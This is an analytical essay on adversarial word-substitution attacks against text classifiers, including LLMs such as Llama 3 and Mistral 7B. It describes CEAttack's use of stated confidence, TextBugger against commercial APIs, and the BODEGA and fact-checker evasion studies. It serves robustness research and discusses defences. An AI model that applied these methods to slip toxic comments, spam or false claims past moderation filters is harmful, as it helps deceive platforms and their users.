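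μ_c = α_c / Σⱼ αⱼ

Here α_c is the total for label c. The formula gives the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Formento and colleagues don't specify exactly how to build the totals. On one reading, each label starts at 1, and every guess adds 1 plus its confidence value.

Suppose a model makes six guesses about "The plot is dull and the acting is weak". Four are negative, with confidence values of 4, 4, 4 and 3, and two are positive, with values of 2 and 1. The total for negative is 1 + 4 + 15 = 20 and the total for positive is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so the score for negative is 20 / 26, or 0.77. After the attacker replaces "weak" with "feeble", three guesses are negative, each with a value of 3, and three are positive, each with a value of 2. The totals are now 13 and 10, so the score for negative falls to 0.57. The label is still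 negative, but the attacker knows from the lower score that "feeble" helped.

CEAttack picks up to five words at random and tries synonyms for each, found with counter-fitted vectors. It keeps a replacement that lowers the current label's score, and otherwise moves to the next word. Like TextFooler, it starts from the original text and adds changes to it.

In one example, the classifier gave a review that praised "a refreshingly serious look at young women" a score of 0.13 for negative. Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised the score to 0.33, and then replacing "look" with "heed" raised it to 0.78, which switched the label. The resulting phrase, "a blithely serious heed at young women", is not natural English, even though every successful text had to have an angular similarity of at least 0.84, about the same minimum as in TextAttack's version of TextFooler.

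### Results on Llama 3 and Mistral 7B

Formento and colleagues tested CEAttack on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and on Mistral 7B, both small, older models. They used three datasets: SST-2, AG's News and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require combining several facts. They compared CEAttack with TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, two label-only attacks that begin with a heavily altered text.

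They also tested the stated confidence itself on 500 examples. The calibration error is the average gap between the confidence score and the share of answers that are correct, so 0 is perfect. The AUROC measures how well the scores separate two groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Here the groups appear to be the labels, such as positive and negative reviews, rather than right and wrong answers.

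| Model and dataset | Accuracy before | Calibration error | AUROC | Success: CEAttack | Success: SSPAttack | Success: TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, SST-2 | 90.6% | 0.13 | 0.97 | 19.7% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3, AG's News | 61.6% | 0.14 | 0.93 | 30.7% | 26.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3, StrategyQA | 60.2% | 0.05 | 0.66 | 45.7% | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| Mistral 7B, SST-2 | 87.9% | 0.15 | 0.95 | 17.9% | 14.1% | 16.1% |
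| Mistral 7B, AG's News | 66.0% | 0.12 | 0.88 | 38.3% | 20.0% | 26.4% |
| Mistral 7B, StrategyQA | 59.9% | 0.13 | 0.64 | 39.3% | 31.0% | 26.2% |

CEAttack had the highest success rate in all six cases. A third baseline, which uses no feedback, never exceeded 3.6%. The comparison is fairer than many between label-only attacks because all the successful texts met the same similarity threshold. CEAttack's texts had average similarities of 0.88 to 0.93, which were at least as high as SSPAttack's and either equal to TextHoaxer's or up to 0.02 lower.

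Formento and colleagues describe Llama 3 as well calibrated and Mistral as reasonably so. This is generous, since a calibration error of 0.13 means the scores were off by 13 percentage points on average. For both models, the attack succeeded more often on StrategyQA than on the other two datasets, even though the AUROC there was not far above chance. Good calibration therefore doesn't explain why the attack works.

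The attack may not need accurate confidence scores. It only has to know which of two wordings of the same text gets the lower score, and that order would stay the same if a model always overstated its confidence by 20 points. Neither measure tests this, because both compare different texts. The high success rates on StrategyQA more likely arose because both models got only about 60% of its yes-or-no questions right. Many of their answers were probably close to guesses, which a small change can flip. Requiring the model to be reliably right about the original text, as with a = 0.9, could remove many of these successes.

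Formento and colleagues expect stated confidence to become more accurate in larger models, which would strengthen the attack. Their experiment can't confirm this for 2026 models. Husain and Saha treat calibration as an extra step that makes scores more useful as estimates of confidence, even for the decision models released in autumn 2026, so developers can't assume the raw scores are accurate.

### What stated confidence costs in queries

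Formento and colleagues report that CEAttack's successful attacks averaged 11 to 43 queries, compared with 20 to 159 for SSPAttack and 46 to 184 for TextHoaxer. These averages exclude failed attacks. The number of queries per adversarial text is roughly the average over all attacks divided by the success rate.

| Model and dataset | CEAttack | SSPAttack | TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, SST-2 | 111 | 114 | 296 |
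| Llama 3, AG's News | 139 | 163 | 125 |
| Llama 3, StrategyQA | 19 | 27 | 78 |
| Mistral 7B, SST-2 | 130 | 94 | 242 |
| Mistral 7B, AG's News | 112 | 174 | 91 |
| Mistral 7B, StrategyQA | 22 | 28 | 64 |

By this measure, CEAttack uses the fewest queries in only three of the six cases, and in one of those the margin is very small. The label-only attacks probably stop early when their random replacements fail to change the label, so their failed attempts use few queries. It is also unclear whether the two prompts count as one query or two. If they count as one, the attacker makes twice as many calls to the model as reported.

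### Is this still label-only access?

CEAttack receives no scores from the provider, so it is black-box even in Formento and colleagues' strict sense. But the attacker has to write the instruction in order to ask the model for 20 guesses and a confidence rating for each. An outsider cannot do this if a company has fixed the instruction and shows only the label, so CEAttack needs more access than HLA or LBA.

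The instruction also affects what the success rates mean. In the experiment, the classifier's label was the one with the highest μ_c, so the two confidence prompts were part of F. A text that changes this label may still be classified correctly when the model is simply told to answer "positive" or "negative". An attacker could use the confidence prompts to write a text and then submit it to a company's classifier built on the same model, but this would be a transfer attack, and the experiment doesn't measure how often that succeeds.

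An attacker who sees only labels could instead estimate a score by submitting the same text many times, but small differences take many queries to detect. In the earlier example, replacing "weak" with "fragile" lowered the score for "negative" from 95% to 90%. If the label varied between runs in the same proportions, the attacker would need more than 400 runs of each version to detect that difference reliably, and TextFooler may test 50 synonyms for a single word.

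## Which real attackers does the definition describe?

Jin and colleagues' definition describes an attacker who has one particular text, needs the classifier to label it differently and must keep the new version close to the original. Few real attackers are in that position. Many can choose which text to start from, and most only need the new version to serve the same purpose as the original.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by where their input comes from and what they may do to it. Some attackers are given an input they can't choose, and must either make changes nobody could detect or preserve its content, even if the changes are obvious. Others may submit any input that looks genuine, or any input that contains some required content. The least restricted attackers may submit anything. The paper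 is mainly about images, but Morris and colleagues based their four constraint families on these categories.

The table applies this to text. The entries are judgements, and some of the examples are made up.

| Attacker | Category | Semantics | Grammaticality | Overlap | Non-suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee adjusting a press statement that a manager will compare with the approved version | indistinguishable change | yes | yes | yes | yes |
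| Student with a plagiarised paper | preserves content | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Uploader of an illegal PDF | preserves content | yes | no | no | no |
| Spreader of false news | required content | the claim only | yes | no | yes |
| Spammer | required content | the offer only | no | no | sometimes |
| Writer of fake restaurant reviews | looks genuine | no | yes | no | yes |
| Customer who types anything that gets a support system to connect them to a person | unconstrained | no | no | no | no |

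Only the employee clearly needs to meet both of Jin and colleagues' conditions, and that example is contrived. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling case. Subtle changes often help because they make an attack easier to deny and slower to discover, but an attacker who can't find one that works can make a larger change or start from a different input. By contrast, *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls it "necessary" for attacks to be imperceptible.

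Requiring a minimum word overlap with the original would hinder a student trying to evade a plagiarism checker. The checker compares the paper with its source, so the student wants to keep the argument but change the wording.

### Readers who know that the text is altered

Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid. An automatic system looks for copies of the broadcast, so the attacker crops the picture or films a television screen. Viewers can see the changes but don't mind, because they can still watch the fight.

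The same goes for the illegally shared PDF in Morris and colleagues' example. Its readers "tacitly collude" with the uploader, so a non-suspicion constraint would reject changes that work well for the uploader.

How much an attacker may change the text depends on the document. Readers of a technical manual may accept a synonym in every sentence. Readers of a novel want the author's own words, and might prefer misspellings they can mentally correct to synonyms. A sentence encoder could easily give the synonyms a higher similarity score than the misspellings, which would suit the manual but not the novel.

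### Attackers with no original text

A spammer who writes a message from scratch has no original X to compare with X_adv, so the similarity condition can't apply at any threshold. It can apply only if the spammer has to get one particular message through the filter, because that message is then X.

Attackers who can choose their text may not need to change it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary examples and hopes the classifier gets one wrong. Suppose a filter misses 5% of spam and a spammer sends 20 different messages. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one message gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The attack success rate leaves out these messages because it covers only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before any changes.

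A defence against synonym swaps can make this attacker's job easier. If it raises the share of missed spam from 5% to 8%, the chance rises to 81%, even if the filter now resists rewording well. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, puts less weight on the number of errors and argues that it also matters whether attackers can find errors easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. His point is fair for a spammer who needs to send one particular message and can't rely on luck.

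A researcher therefore has to know what the text must still do and who will read it before choosing the similarity threshold ε. The employee may need a very high threshold, the uploader may need a different similarity measure, and the spammer doesn't need a threshold.

### Commercial services in 2018

Li and colleagues tested TextBugger on commercial services, including Google Cloud NLP, Microsoft Azure Text Analytics, IBM Watson and Amazon's AWS Comprehend. On IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against both Amazon and Microsoft. For Amazon, they report a time of 4.61 seconds and 97% similarity to the original text. Human readers still recognised 94.9% of the adversarial texts correctly. Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which promised to fix them in the next version, so these rates describe only the versions tested.

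In one example, Amazon's service rated a film review negative with 100% confidence. After small changes to "unfortunately", "terrible" and "weak", it rated the review positive with 89% confidence. In another, Google's Perspective rated a comment 92% toxic, then 78% non-toxic after some of the swear words were misspelled.

The obvious attacker in the second example is someone posting an insult who wants readers to understand it and the filter to miss it. A misspelled swear word can do both. It is harder to see who gains when a program counts a hostile review as praise, because anyone who wants to raise a film's ranking can simply write a positive review, even if, as Li and colleagues point out, some services use the sentiment of reviews to rank films and products.

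Li and colleagues allow for differences between scenarios. They call the similarity function "domain-specific", and their ε stands for how much a text may change and still be useful.

### False news and the BODEGA benchmark

Someone spreading false news has a clearer motive to attack a classifier. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, imagine a foreign actor who wants to cause panic with the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" If a social network blocks it, the actor can try again with "coming" instead of "approaching".

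Their benchmark, BODEGA, covers four tasks: recognising articles from highly partisan outlets, finding propaganda in single sentences, checking claims against evidence and detecting rumours in Twitter threads. It has no similarity threshold. Przybyła and colleagues argue that there is no easy way to choose one that guarantees the correct label, least of all for something as subtle as credibility. They score each text instead:

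BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's label changes and 0 if it doesn't. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. The character score is:

1 − (number of character edits) / (length of the longer text)

Changing "approaching" to "coming" takes seven edits, and the headline has 67 characters, so the character score is 1 − 7/67, or 0.90. If the semantic score is also 0.90 (a made-up value), the BODEGA score is 0.81 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. An attack's overall score is the average over all the texts attacked.

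The table gives results for partisan news, averaged over four classifiers: a small neural network, BERT, and two sizes of Gemma, a language model Google released in 2024.

| Attack | Labels changed | Semantic score | Character score | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| PWWS | 79% | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| BAE | 60% | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| DeepWordBug | 33% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

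PWWS and BAE almost tie, but they would suit different attackers. Someone with hundreds of articles to spread might prefer PWWS, while someone with a single article whose message must be preserved might prefer BAE. The formula avoids a threshold, but it fixes how much success counts relative to similarity, and the right weighting also depends on the attacker.

The choice of attacker also affects the results. BODEGA's targeted version counts only non-credible texts that the classifier had caught, which are the ones a spreader of false news cares about. Against BERT, the best score on rumours was 0.39 in the targeted version and 0.20 in the untargeted one, but on fact-checking it was 0.41 targeted and 0.53 untargeted. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the targeted fact-checking test, the best score against the larger Gemma model was 0.52, compared with 0.41 against BERT.

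Przybyła and colleagues also read the 20 highest-scoring texts from each task in BERT-Attack's run against the small neural network. Of these 80 texts, 82.5% kept their meaning well enough to count as successes. The sample is favourable because it contains only the best scores against the weakest classifier, but 8 of the 20 rumours still failed.

Two examples show why one similarity threshold can't serve all four tasks. In a fact-checking text, the attack changed a film's date from 1986 to 1987, which made a true claim false, so the attack was worthless. In a long partisan article, it changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo", which also introduced a factual error, but the attack succeeded because the article kept its slant.

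BODEGA is less realistic about access. Its attackers see confidence scores, know the classifier's general design and training data, and can send unlimited queries. BERT-Attack used an average of 910 queries per partisan article. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation. Bethany and colleagues say that a later attack tested on the same benchmark, in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), still needs the classifier's scores.

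### Fact-checkers that return only a verdict

Bethany and colleagues give their own attacker much less access, with only a true-or-false verdict and ten tries per claim. The attacker can't see the evidence the system found, or tell whether a mistake came from searching for evidence or from comparing it with the claim. But they know whether the claim is true, which is realistic for someone spreading a claim they know to be false.

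Under these conditions, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of the claims against a system called Verifact, 30.4% against one called ICL and 20.0% against Perplexity's Sonar model, which searches the web. Against ClaimBuster, an older system that finds evidence by matching keywords, it succeeded on 97.0%. That figure may overstate the attack's usefulness, because the study counted ClaimBuster's "not enough info" replies as wrong answers. Such a reply does little for someone spreading false news if the platform then withholds the claim or sends it to a person for review.

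The study also tried to change labels both from false to true and from true to false, and its headline rates combine the two. Someone spreading false claims needs only the first kind of attack. About 85% of the claims in the full dataset were false, so the combined rates are probably a reasonable guide to that kind.

The study's similarity thresholds were based on three people's judgements of 200 pairs of claims from the same dataset. The thresholds are therefore specific to short political claims, as they should be, because a threshold should fit its scenario. However, nobody rated the successful rewrites.

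These rewrites also show how poorly a limit on overlap fits this attacker. They averaged 132 to 159 characters and differed from the originals by 70 to 86 character edits, which gives a BODEGA character score of roughly 0.44 to 0.47. The score would therefore fall by more than half because of changes in wording that don't matter to an attacker who only needs readers to understand the claim.

A defender can counter attacks without changing the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social network might ban an attacker after the first attempt or let users report what the filter missed. Bethany and colleagues had a language model simplify every claim before it reached the fact-checker, which lowered the attack's success rate against ICL from 30.4% to 10.6%.

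### The definition as a test of consistency

Jin and colleagues' definition can be useful even when no attacker fits it. Two customers with no intent to attack may describe the same billing error in slightly different words, and a shop's classifier should send both messages to the same department. On this reading, an adversarial text is evidence that the classifier treats near-equivalent texts differently, and the attack is a way to search for such cases.

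Gilmer and colleagues accept this as a reason to study small changes, as long as researchers don't present it as security work. If a change is so small that the correct label stays the same, a researcher can test the classifier on the new text without asking anyone to label it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) makes a similar distinction. It accepts noticeable errors in adversarial texts only if the purpose is to make the model more robust, and calls for imperceptible changes in a practical attack. The illegal PDF is an exception because it is a practical attack that doesn't need imperceptible changes.

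A spammer may accept a change in meaning if the message still sells the product, but a consistency test needs a threshold that reliably preserves the correct label. A text that deserves a new label is useless for the test, so researchers have to check ε against human labels for their task and encoder. A sentence threshold of 0.2, as in TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack, is far too low to preserve labels reliably.

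The first condition also makes more sense on this reading. It counts a rewording as a success even if it corrects the classifier's mistake, which is odd for an attack but reasonable for a consistency test. A classifier that labels one wording of a review positive and an equivalent wording negative is inconsistent, whichever label is correct.

Realistic limits on access and queries matter only for security. Developers testing their own classifier can read its scores and gradients and run it as often as their computing budget allows. A spammer is unlikely to use a genetic search that needs thousands of queries per text for a few extra successes, but the search can be useful to a developer because each extra success that preserves the correct label is another inconsistency to fix.
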